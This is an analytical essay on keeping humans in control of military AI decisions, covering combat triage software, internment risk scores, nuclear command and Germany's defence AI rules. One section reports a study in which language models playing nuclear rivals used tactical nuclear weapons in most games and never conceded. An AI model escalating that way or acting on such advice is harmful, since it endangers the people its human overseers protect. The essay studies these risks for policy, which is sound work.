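Triage means deciding which casualties to treat or transport first. Civilian hospitals do this too, but by using resources carefully they can often treat everyone eventually. The physician Vivienne Nathanson notes that in war, supplies are more likely to run out, so triage more often decides who lives, and medical staff face more pressure to favour one group.

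Armies originally used triage to preserve manpower and put the wounded soldier's health second, according to *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts*. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949 instead allows "only urgent medical reasons" to justify treating one person before another. A captured enemy with a bleeding artery must therefore be treated before a colonel with a broken wrist. The ICRC stresses that nationality gives nobody priority.

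Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty reprinted in the ICRC's *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010). Its Article 11 protects the physical and mental health and integrity of people, including wounded civilians, who are in enemy hands or detained because of the conflict. Nobody may endanger them by an "unjustified act or omission", so leaving a prisoner untreated can break the rule, as can injuring him. The article also bans any medical procedure that the prisoner's state of health does not call for. The United States, which never joined the protocol, supports these principles but does not accept a prisoner's right to refuse surgery, according to Air University's *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol*.

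Armies do not always treat the wounded in order of medical need. Wiggins (2026) describes recent arguments for "reverse triage" in large-scale combat, under which medics would first treat the soldiers who can return to duty soonest. Supporters argue that winning the war quickly heals the most people in the long run, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 12. *Clinical Partnering* discusses a less overt departure from medical need, an eligibility policy under which international forces normally send local casualties to local hospitals, even where these are much worse than their own.

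These articles restrict only the reasons for ranking casualties and do not require a human to rank them. But Article 16 of the protocol forbids anyone to compel medical staff to act against medical ethics. Medics may therefore refuse a commander who wants reverse triage, whereas if software ranks the casualties, the commander may only need to change a setting.

### How In the Moment models a medic

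In 2022 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme to find out when people would hand such decisions to software. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), sought algorithms that could take over "human-off-the-loop" decisions in fields such as combat triage, rather than only advise on them.

DARPA's In the Moment program deliberately chose cases in which trusted experts disagree, so engineers can't test its algorithms against an agreed correct answer, as they usually do with software. *Developing Algorithms That Make Decisions Aligned With Human Experts* (DARPA, 2022) explains that the idea for testing them came from medical imaging. Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, so researchers check whether an algorithm's line falls within the range of the experts' lines. The program applies a similar test to choices about patients.

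In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) give a medic a series of hard choices, each meant to bring out one attribute. One attribute is the number of lives saved, and a medic who scores high on it may treat several moderately injured patients instead of one who is severely injured. A medic who scores high on quality of life, another attribute, favours patients likely to recover good function. The researchers record each attribute as a probability distribution because the same medic does not always choose the same way. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but they asked fewer and filled the gaps by statistical smoothing.

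They then compare the medic's distribution P with the machine's distribution Q, using a measure called Jensen–Shannon divergence. It takes the average of the two, M, works out how far P and Q each lie from M, and averages those two distances:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where D(P‖M) is the sum of p × log₂(p/m) over all the options.

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In a simplified case, a medic chooses the larger group of patients 80 per cent of the time. A machine that chooses it 60 per cent of the time scores about 0.03, and one that chooses it 20 per cent of the time scores about 0.28.

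A perfect score is possible even when the medic and the machine often disagree. If each chooses the larger group in 80 per cent of cases, but they make their exceptions in different cases, they disagree about 40 per cent of all cases, and their matching averages would not help the patients in those cases.

*Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), by the contractor Kitware, describes how the company makes a machine choose as a particular medic would. A language model scores how strongly each option reflects each attribute in the medic's profile, and a separate calculation then picks the option closest to that profile. This lets an outsider see which attributes produced the choice.

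*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the latest published results. It covers 64 military medical staff, and most of those recruited were combat medics. Participants trusted a machine more if its choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so similarity accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. When they had to delegate to either a machine aligned with a human profile or an unaligned one, they chose the aligned machine 85 per cent of the time.

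Both options were machines, so that 85 per cent doesn't show that medics would hand over 85 per cent of their decisions, or that they would prefer the machine to a colleague. Similarity also can't show that patients would do better. A British trial used the same methods in October 2025, and the participants learned only afterwards that the "medic" they were judging was AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account of the trial by the government laboratory Dstl, gives no results.

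A more serious problem is that two of the four attributes McVay and colleagues tested are not medical reasons for prioritising a patient. "Merit focus" is how far a medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened, and "affiliation focus" is how far she favours patients connected to her own unit. *ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of an injured thief and the person who tried to stop him. The baseline model treats the thief first because his injuries are worse, which follows the principle of Article 12. The aligned model departs from that principle by treating the other person first.

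Researchers can measure such preferences without approving of them, and it is useful to know that medics have them. But a medic who favours her own unit will tend to trust a machine that favours it too. If an army decided whether to field the machine based on whether medics like her trusted it, the army could automate a breach of the Geneva Conventions.

### Three casualties and one seat

Suppose a helicopter has one free seat and the next flight is three hours away. Three people need surgery, and software makes the following predictions.

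| Casualty | Survival if flown now | Survival if flown later | Other effect of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured enemy rifleman, abdominal wound | 20% | 5% | None |
| Corporal, chest wound | 90% | 60% | None |
| Drone pilot, crushed hand | 99% | 99% | Chance of keeping the hand falls from 80% to 10% |

These are medical predictions, which doctors can check against what happened to earlier patients. A machine may well make them more accurately than a medic working in the dark under fire.

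Who should fly depends on the triage rule as well as the predictions. If the rule is to help the person in the greatest danger, the rifleman gets the seat. If it is to save as many lives as possible, the corporal gets it, because flying him gives 1.94 expected survivors out of three, against 1.79 for flying the rifleman. Reverse triage would favour the pilot if she can return to duty soonest.

Article 12 rules out the last reason but does not clearly choose between the other two, because both are medical and "urgent" could describe either the patient closest to death or the one who loses most by waiting. The pilot also has a medical claim, since surgery now would probably save her hand. Giving her the seat instead of the corporal would lower his chance of living by 30 percentage points and raise her chance of keeping the hand by 70, which makes sense only if a hand is worth more than three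 sevenths of a life. Few people would value a hand that highly. But if waiting reduced the corporal's chance by only two points, the threshold would fall to one thirty-fifth of a life, and reasonable medics might disagree about whether a hand is worth that much, which patient data cannot settle.

Uncertain predictions make it harder to see the choice behind a ranking. If the corporal's chance of survival on the later flight is between 50 and 80 per cent, flying him now might gain less than flying the rifleman. A screen that shows only "corporal first" hides both the uncertain prediction and the rule used to rank the patients. The medic should see the prediction and the rule separately, so that she can accept the prediction but reject the rule.

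Software has one clear advantage over a tired medic, which is that an inspector can test it more thoroughly. The inspector can swap the uniforms in the example, making the corporal the prisoner and the rifleman a comrade, and run it again thousands of times. If the ranking changes, the software is using a criterion the law forbids.

### When no medic can be reached

After a large attack, there may be no medic available to check a machine's output. DARPA runs a separate contest, the Triage Challenge, because disasters and attacks often involve far more victims than medical responders. DARPA's *Demonstrating the Full Potential of Rapid, Life-saving Triage* describes the final event, in which machines have to find casualties, assess injuries and record vital signs, and in another part work alongside medics. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*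 (2025) presents one system for such assessments and describes a plan to keep a human in the loop, so that the system supports expert responders rather than replacing them.

That plan is sensible as long as a responder can answer. But suppose jamming has cut the link to a drone carrying one tourniquet, and the drone finds two wounded soldiers some distance apart. One is conscious and bleeding heavily from the leg. If a rule reserves the choice for a human, the drone has to circle until someone replies, and that soldier may bleed to death within minutes.

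Reserving the decision for a human would protect neither soldier. When a sentry gun waits for approval, the delay usually spares the person in front of it, but here the delay may kill a wounded soldier. The drone may well choose the wrong soldier, but that is better than leaving both without help. Full autonomy seems justified here, provided a human has set the medical rule beforehand and the drone hands over to a medic as soon as it can reach one.

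The permission should let a machine give help but not withdraw it. *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* distinguishes deciding whom to treat first from ending one patient's treatment in favour of a new arrival. Someone is usually already present when treatment is under way, so there is less reason to let a machine end it. A machine also should not be able to mark anyone as beyond help, because a medic who arrives later may believe the mark and walk past, much as people deferred to the robot's advice in the experiments on drone strikes.

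### Internment and risk scores

An officer deciding whether to detain someone usually has time to think. Armies may legally hold captured soldiers until the fighting ends without showing that each one is dangerous, but the law is stricter about detaining civilians. The Fourth Geneva Convention distinguishes foreigners on the territory of a party to the conflict from the population of occupied territory (Bruxelles2, 2022).

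Article 42 of the Fourth Geneva Convention allows a party to a conflict to intern foreigners on its own territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Article 43 entitles them to have a court or administrative board reconsider the decision as soon as possible, and then at least twice a year. In occupied territory, Article 78 requires "imperative reasons of security", a regular procedure, a right of appeal and, if possible, a review every six months. In the Čelebići case of 1998, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that states may never intern civilians collectively and must justify each person's internment individually.

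The lawyer Ashley Deeks predicted in 2018 that armies would adopt risk-scoring software from the criminal courts. This software estimates how likely a person is to commit a violent act by comparing him with people in past records. It could help an internment board by finding reports that an officer overlooked, flagging that two men with the same name share a file, or listing detainees whose reviews are overdue.

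A predictive program would be much less useful for deciding whom to intern. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 men in an occupied district would carry out an attack, and that a program flags 80 of them and 995 of the others (5 per cent). If the army interned everyone flagged, more than nine in ten internees would be men who would not have carried out an attack. An officer could instead treat a flag only as a reason to open a file. She would then have 1,075 files to read instead of 20,000, but this would help only if she read them.

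The army would also struggle to find out how accurate the program is. If a man who was left free attacks a convoy, the army learns that leaving him free was a mistake, but a man who was interned cannot show that he would not have attacked anyone. The army can therefore identify wrongful releases from its records much more easily than wrongful internments, and engineers who adjust the program to reduce known errors will make it intern more people.

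Risk scores also fit badly with a detainee's right to review. He needs to know the case against him to answer it, and he should be able to go home when the danger has passed. A score based on his age, his relatives and his phone's past locations will be much the same in six months, whatever he does. A human board can ask whether a relative has left the country or the front has moved. People should therefore decide whether to intern someone and whether to keep him interned, and they must give reasons he can challenge. A state could still let software order a release when nobody has carried out the review in time, though it would have to accept that some of those released might be dangerous.

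### Whether liberty belongs on the list

Internment takes away a person's liberty even if it does them no physical harm. A rule about life and bodily integrity covers internees only because camps are dangerous. It may not cover people under "assigned residence", the milder measure in Articles 42 and 78, which confines them to a particular place outside a camp.

The interest test has strange results if it covers life and bodily integrity but not liberty. Air University quotes American guidance that allows commanders to order vaccinations for prisoners of war. An injection physically interferes with the body, so on a literal reading of the test a human must decide on every one. The same reading allows a machine to confine a healthy woman to her village for five years, though most people would prefer the injection.

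But adding liberty to the test would make it very broad. Curfews, checkpoints and travel permits all restrict liberty, and an occupying army makes thousands of such decisions. The reasons for involving a human also differ, because the case for one in triage concerns how to weigh one patient's body against another's, whereas a detainee has a right to a hearing even when nobody's health is at stake. A separate rule for prolonged detention, based on the right to review, would protect detainees better than a very broad definition of bodily integrity.

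### A threshold for the interest test

Decisions in triage and detention don't select or attack targets, so the function test reserves none of them for humans. The interest test reserves the decision about who gets the seat on the helicopter, and most decisions to intern someone. It also reserves decisions about the route of every ambulance, the rations in every camp, when mechanics check a lorry's brakes, and whether to post a soldier to the front, because each can lead to someone's death or ill health. Officers who had to approve all of these would soon sign them as quickly as B. approved names in Gaza.

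The test therefore needs a threshold, which could be based on severity, as in Article 11. The article protects health and integrity in general, but an act or omission is a grave breach only if it is wilful and "seriously endangers" them. A rule could similarly reserve for humans only the decisions that may kill or seriously injure someone, which would leave out routine vaccinations.

A rule based on severity alone would also cover the brakes, since a crash can kill. The rule therefore needs a threshold of probability too, but an army could evade it by dividing a large risk into small ones. Suppose each route chosen by an ambulance program carries a one in 10,000 chance of causing a death that a better route would have avoided. At that level of risk, an officer doesn't need to approve each route. Yet at 50,000 routes a year, the program would cause about five deaths annually. The threshold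 should therefore apply to the program as a whole as well as to each route, so that a human decides whether to use the program, how much risk to allow, and whether to withdraw it once the deaths are counted.

The corporal's 30 points are far above any plausible threshold and a single brake check is far below it, so it matters less that any exact figure will be somewhat arbitrary.

The drone with the tourniquet passes both thresholds, but making it wait for a human could kill the patient. The rule therefore needs an exception for cases in which no human can decide in time and doing nothing would probably be worse than letting the machine decide. An army could create such cases by buying drones and cutting the number of medics, so the exception should not excuse a shortage the army could reasonably have avoided.

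## Launching nuclear weapons

Governments agree more widely on keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons than on any other limit to military AI. Their promises are short, and the best known covers only the decision to use the weapons, which software can shape well before a leader makes it.

### From a warning to a launch

Suppose a satellite detects the heat of several rocket engines over an enemy missile field. Software compares the signal with known launches and raises an alarm. Officers then assess the alarm, for instance by checking whether radar shows the same missiles. Advisers tell the president what the attack could destroy and which responses are ready. If she orders a strike, the armed forces send a coded message to crews in silos, submarines and aircraft, who verify it and then fire. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so the president may have only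 a few minutes to decide.

She can do little in that time to check what she is told. If software has raised the alarm, rated it 98 per cent likely to be real and recommended one of three prepared strikes, she has hardly any independent grounds for refusing. Her approval could then provide as little scrutiny as the 20-second reviews that B. described in Gaza.

The commander of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission, according to remarks by Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Kimball warned that faster processing could weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as of the final decision. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command until 2025, wanted "a human decision in the loop", as Air & Space Forces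 Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* that AI will not replace humans for key decisions but can flag signs of change long before an analyst would notice them.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

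U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the defence act, sets a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order comes from the command authorities and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The same section supports using AI in early warning networks and planning. It therefore protects the steps after the president has decided, but hardly limits the information software may give the president beforehand.

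The broadest text is *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a non-binding UN General Assembly resolution of 1 December 2025. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on using nuclear weapons.

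| Commitment | Steps it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| American, British and French statements, 2022 | All actions "critical" to informing or executing the decision | Which actions are critical |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use the weapons | Warning, assessment, advice and transmission |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Checking and carrying out the president's order | How far AI may shape warning and advice |
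| UN resolution, 2025 | Command, control and communications as a whole | What counts as enough control |

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). The United States voted no, although the resolution takes note of the pledge Biden had made with Xi.

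American diplomats said they opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because they feared a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A government can object to international regulation and still keep humans in charge of its own weapons. The scope of the nuclear resolution may also have been a problem. Promising a human decision gives up little, but a state that promises human oversight of the whole command system might have to explain how its warning software works.

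International law does not settle who or what may decide to launch nuclear weapons. The International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion addressed only whether anyone may use them. The court advised that using them would generally break humanitarian law, but it could not decide whether this held for a state whose survival was at stake.

### What changed in 2026

Governments added little to these promises in 2026. When the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty met in April and May to review it, early drafts of their final document included a statement that humans must keep control of nuclear command. The Non-Aligned Movement, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea were among those that supported some version of it. Russia called the statement unnecessary, and the drafters removed it, according to *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026).

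Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open as a bargaining chip. The evidence for this is thin, because InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the language in earlier drafts. The sentence would have had no effect in any case, because the conference ended without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, attribute this largely to a dispute over Iran.

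The United States and China went somewhat further in talks between their leaders. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to improve crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

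Bessent's version is wider than the 2024 pledge because it is not limited to nuclear weapons, but it is much less firmly established. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. The Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI in general "remains under human control". Neither account defines a "major" operation, and a human could be "involved" without making the decision.

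On 4 December the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons, and warned about AI in both command and early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and a few minutes later it reported four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines.

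Opponents of automation often ask what would have happened if a computer had been in Petrov's place. The German lawyer Dederer argues in *Letale Autonome Waffensysteme (LAWS)* that the case can also support automation. Petrov had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so an attack with only five made no sense. Software with the same rule might have dismissed the alarm at least as reliably, and without hesitating.

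A computer programmed with Petrov's rule, that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, would have treated the false alarm of November 1979 as genuine. American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers found the mistake by checking the satellites and radars directly, which a computer could also do if someone had thought to program it to. An enemy who learned of the rule could also exploit it by starting with five missiles aimed at the leadership.

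Petrov's case shows that a human can stop a false warning produced by a machine. We can't infer from it how often humans do so, just as we can't infer an error rate from the Tornado or Flight 655. The record is also biased, because if an officer's mistake had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to study it. We also don't know that Petrov prevented a war, since he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

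The Biden–Xi pledge does not cover the assessment of warnings, which was Petrov's job. A government could replace every officer in his position with software and still keep the pledge, as long as a human gave the final order.

### Perimeter and automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union gave machines part of the decision to retaliate. Its Perimeter system, known in the West as "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that it was still operational. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from former insiders, notably Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command.

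By these accounts, leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. It would then use sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as shock waves and radiation, and test whether its links to the military leadership still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

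If those officers were free to refuse, Perimeter was not fully autonomous, because a human still had to approve the launch. Soviet designers reportedly considered a version without a crew, but the leadership rejected it. Still, the officers relied on the machine to determine that the country was under attack and that its leaders were probably dead, and they had few ways to check from inside a sealed bunker.

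The argument for a system like Perimeter is that it deters an attack on the leadership, because an enemy who can kill the leaders within minutes can no longer hope that nobody will be left to order retaliation. Yarynich thought it also made a mistaken launch less likely, since leaders who know that retaliation will follow in any case can wait before launching. Suppose a country receives 100 serious warnings, of which one is real. If its leaders wait for explosions instead of firing on every warning, they avoid starting 99 wars by mistake and can still retaliate against the real attack.

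One weakness of the deterrence argument is that a threat deters only an enemy who knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Submarines at sea can also survive a first strike, and their crews can retaliate without relying on sensors to determine that a war has begun. If deterrence fails, retaliation kills millions of people without saving those already killed. A human might refuse to retaliate, as Orwell refused to shoot the man holding up his trousers. This freedom to refuse is a defect under the deterrence argument, because an enemy might count on it.

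Some governments still find the argument for automating nuclear strikes attractive. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an "automatic" nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, although this may mean that officers have their orders in advance. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

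### Language models in simulated crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one.

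At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne suspects that training had taught the model a restraint that pressure could overcome, but he cannot confirm this because he had no access to the training. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios themselves.

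These results are weak evidence of how likely a real nuclear war is. The states were invented, a side that was behind at the deadline lost, and some of the instructions warned that an opportunity might not come again. No humans played the same games for comparison, so the rules may explain part of the escalation. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare language models with national security experts, in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it found the models significantly more aggressive. The three models Payne tested are now old, and newer ones may play differently. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to proliferation and arms control.

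Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so his study is more relevant to the advice leaders receive. An army that tested an advisory model only in exercises without time limits might conclude that it gives cautious advice, then get quite different advice when missiles are 20 minutes away. Most of the promises do not clearly rule out using a model this way.

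### Why this line was easier to draw

Governments gave up little when they promised to leave the launch decision to humans. A country with submarines at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, so it gains almost nothing by saving the two minutes a president needs to decide. By contrast, a ship defending itself against a missile may have only seconds. A country has more to gain from delegating the launch decision, and so more reason to want a system like Perimeter, if its few missiles are all in known locations or its leaders expect to die in the first strike.

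Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are also rare. No country has used one in war since 1945, so requiring a president to approve every launch adds nothing to her daily work. Requiring her to approve every air strike in Iran would have meant approving more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are so rare that a machine has no record of real cases by which anyone could judge it, so engineers would have to rely on simulations. If a program handles 300 simulated alarms without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A 1 per cent chance of error means 0.05 expected deaths per alarm for a gun that might wrongly kill five people, but 500,000 for a launch that might kill 50 million. To reduce the launch figure to 0.05, the error rate would have to be one in a billion, and engineers would need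 about three billion simulated alarms without a mistake to show it.

Nobody has shown that either software or presidents are right often enough, given the harm a wrongful nuclear launch would cause, so there is reason for caution about both. Requiring human approval can help by adding a second check. Suppose software would wrongly recommend a launch in one false alarm out of 100, and a president would wrongly agree in one out of 20. If their mistakes are independent, only one false alarm in 2,000 would lead to a launch. The president makes the system safer even though she is less reliable than the software. Most of this benefit disappears if she knows only what the software tells her.

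An extra barrier will sometimes delay or prevent a justified launch. With nuclear weapons, that is usually a less serious mistake than an unjustified launch, because a president who has waited can still launch later, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The drone with the tourniquet was the opposite case, since waiting for approval could kill the wounded soldier.

### Conventional attacks under the scale test

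Nuclear and conventional attacks are both irreversible, so the scale test has to distinguish them by the size of the harm. The promises only partly match that distinction, because they cover a small nuclear weapon fired at a warship in mid-ocean but not a night of conventional bombing in a city, which might kill more people.

Governments have a good reason to reserve nuclear launches for humans, because even a small nuclear attack could start a much larger exchange. A scale test should therefore count the harm that a decision may set off as well as the harm it does directly. Some conventional attacks would then meet the test too. A drone that destroys a nuclear-armed state's early warning radar may kill only a few technicians, but that state may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming. Operation Spiderweb is a harder example. Its targets included bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and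 its drones could continue without a signal. Humans had planned the operation for months, so they had made the decision that mattered most under the scale test, even if nobody approved a particular drone's final dive.

Like decisions to launch nuclear weapons, decisions to start a war, attack another country's nuclear forces or breach a large dam are rare, and commanders can usually prepare them days ahead. Requiring human approval therefore adds little burden or delay. An autonomous weapon could take one of these actions by accident, for example if a drone searching for radars attacks an early warning station. Commanders can reduce that risk by marking these sites on the map beforehand and barring the weapon from attacking them.

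The scale test reserves no decisions for humans when applied to ordinary air strikes one at a time. It has more effect on decisions that govern many strikes, such as how many civilian deaths to allow and where to set the threshold for the target list in Gaza. Commanders rarely make such decisions and have time to think about them, so the reasons for reserving a nuclear launch for humans apply better here than to approving a single name.

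## Germany's rule that humans keep control over critical decisions

Since 9 April 2026, Germany's defence ministry, the BMVg, has had a written rule that humans keep control over critical decisions, and that AI supports them but does not decide. The rule is in BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), concept paper K-9000/102, which covers all use of AI by the ministry and the armed forces (the Bundeswehr), from weapons to office work. The ministry does not define "critical".

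According to a footnote, the rule applies to AI on the battlefield and especially to AI in personnel management. Promotions, postings and dismissals can ruin a career, but they seldom cause deaths and do not involve selecting or attacking targets. So the ministry cannot be relying on the function test alone, and it must want to protect more than life and bodily integrity.

### Control without interaction

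In the same chapter, the ministry distinguishes human control from human interaction. Humans take part in selecting and attacking targets whenever possible, but not every use of a weapon requires them to. How much they need to do depends on the situation. They may need to do less in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city.

This wording permits full autonomy. A ship's crew that switches guns such as Phalanx to automatic mode can be in control without approving any individual shot.

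In the ministry's examples, the level of human interaction depends on the distance from civilians rather than the number of lives at stake. A missile that finds and sinks a warship on the high seas might kill 150 sailors and no civilians, while one that hits a parked lorry in a town might kill nobody. Under the interest test, the attack on the warship is the more critical decision, yet the ministry accepts less human interaction there. That makes sense if the human's job is to verify targets and protect civilians, because a warship is easy to identify, but it makes less sense if the aim is to have a human decide on each killing.

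Where nobody approves the individual attack, control has to come from other conditions. Germany and France have agreed on a list, which they want all states in the Geneva talks to accept. In their view, control is sufficient if humans, among other things:

- have suitable training and understand how the weapon works, what effects it has and how its surroundings influence it;
- can evaluate and monitor its reliability;
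- set and validate the rules for its use;
- set precise limits for each mission, including its aim, the types of target, its duration and its area;
- test and certify the weapon so that it is reliable, safe and predictable, and protect it from unauthorised access;
- carry out the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons;
- take responsibility for the decision to use the weapon, for the limits they set, and for any violations of humanitarian law;
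- use the weapon only within a responsible chain of command.

These conditions, like Devitt's proposed advance control directive, might have exposed Patriot's loose criteria before 2003. But they don't require anyone to look at a target before the weapon fires, and they don't cap how large an area or how long a duration an officer can set. An officer could meet every condition and still send a drone to hunt infantry for six hours across ten square kilometres.

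The condition on responsibility is also less firm than it looks. In a passage on documentation, BMVg requires every decision to have a named "responsible person or system component", probably to help engineers trace errors. But nobody can discipline a component or ask it to justify itself, and without a definition of critical decisions, it is unclear which decisions must have a person responsible for them.

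The footnote on personnel makes the rule harder to interpret. If control without interaction is enough for a missile, it should also be enough for a posting, so a general could set the criteria and let software transfer 500 soldiers. The ministry can hardly have intended that. But if a human has to decide on each posting, the ministry requires more human involvement in transferring a sergeant than in sinking a ship.

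### The German definition of lethal autonomous weapons

Germany takes part in international efforts to regulate or outlaw lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The ministry and the Foreign Office define these as weapons meant primarily to use lethal force against persons alone. To meet the definition, a weapon must also perceive its surroundings and its own internal state, assess the situation, decide, act rationally, evaluate the result and learn from it, all "without any human influence and control".

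This definition covers only weapons that meet every part of it. A weapon built to blind people is excluded because it is not lethal, although it violates their bodily integrity. A drone that attacks both infantry and lorries arguably fails the requirement to use force against persons alone. The definition also requires a weapon to be free of all human influence, and no real weapon is, since someone has to build it, launch it and choose where to send it.

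The requirement that the weapon learn is even stranger. Engineers usually train a weapon's software beforehand and leave it unchanged during the mission. The ministry's own rules require the Bundeswehr to keep machine learning separate from operation as a matter of principle, and to validate a system again after retraining. A weapon that learned in combat would therefore break those rules whether or not it killed anyone.

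*Autonome Waffensysteme* (Grünwald and Kehl, 2020), a report for the German parliament's technology assessment office, surveyed the systems that came closest to autonomy at the time. The table shows whether three of them, and the kind of searching drone reported from Ukraine, meet the definition.

| System | Persons alone? | Free of human influence? | Learns in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source | No, radars | No, people choose the area | No |
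| MANTIS, a German gun system against incoming projectiles | No, projectiles and aircraft | No, a crew switches it on | No |
| Sentry gun with an automatic mode | Yes | No, people choose the site and switch it on | Not as far as anyone has reported |
| Drone that searches for infantry by itself | Yes | No, an operator chooses the area | Not as far as anyone has reported |

None of the four is a lethal autonomous weapon under Germany's definition, although the sentry gun and the last drone are what most opponents of these weapons have in mind. Grünwald and Kehl observe that states' definitions regularly reflect their own interests, because people often assume that the definition will determine what a treaty bans. Under its own definition, Germany can call for a ban without giving up any weapon it has or is likely to want.

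The ministry's conditions for human control also apply to autonomous weapons outside the definition. But they are the only protection against those weapons, and they do not reserve for humans the decision to fire at a particular person.

### Dignity and life in the Basic Law

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, could help supply the missing definition. Article 1(1) makes human dignity inviolable and obliges all state authority to respect and protect it. Article 2(2) gives everyone the right to life and physical integrity. Parliament may pass a law that lets the state interfere with this right if the interference is proportionate, but nothing can justify violating someone's dignity.

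Article 2(2) of the Basic Law also protects personal liberty, and under Article 104 only a judge may decide whether to deprive someone of it. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (Frau and Brunner 2026) mentions a 2011 case in which a court in Cologne applied the guarantees of Article 104 to suspected pirates held on a German frigate in the Gulf of Aden. The Basic Law has no similar clause on who must decide whether to kill.

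The leading case on killing by the state concerns hijacked airliners. A 2005 law allowed the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft that someone meant to use as a weapon against people. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006). It reasoned that the passengers and crew cannot escape or influence what happens, and that a state that kills them to save others treats them as "mere objects".

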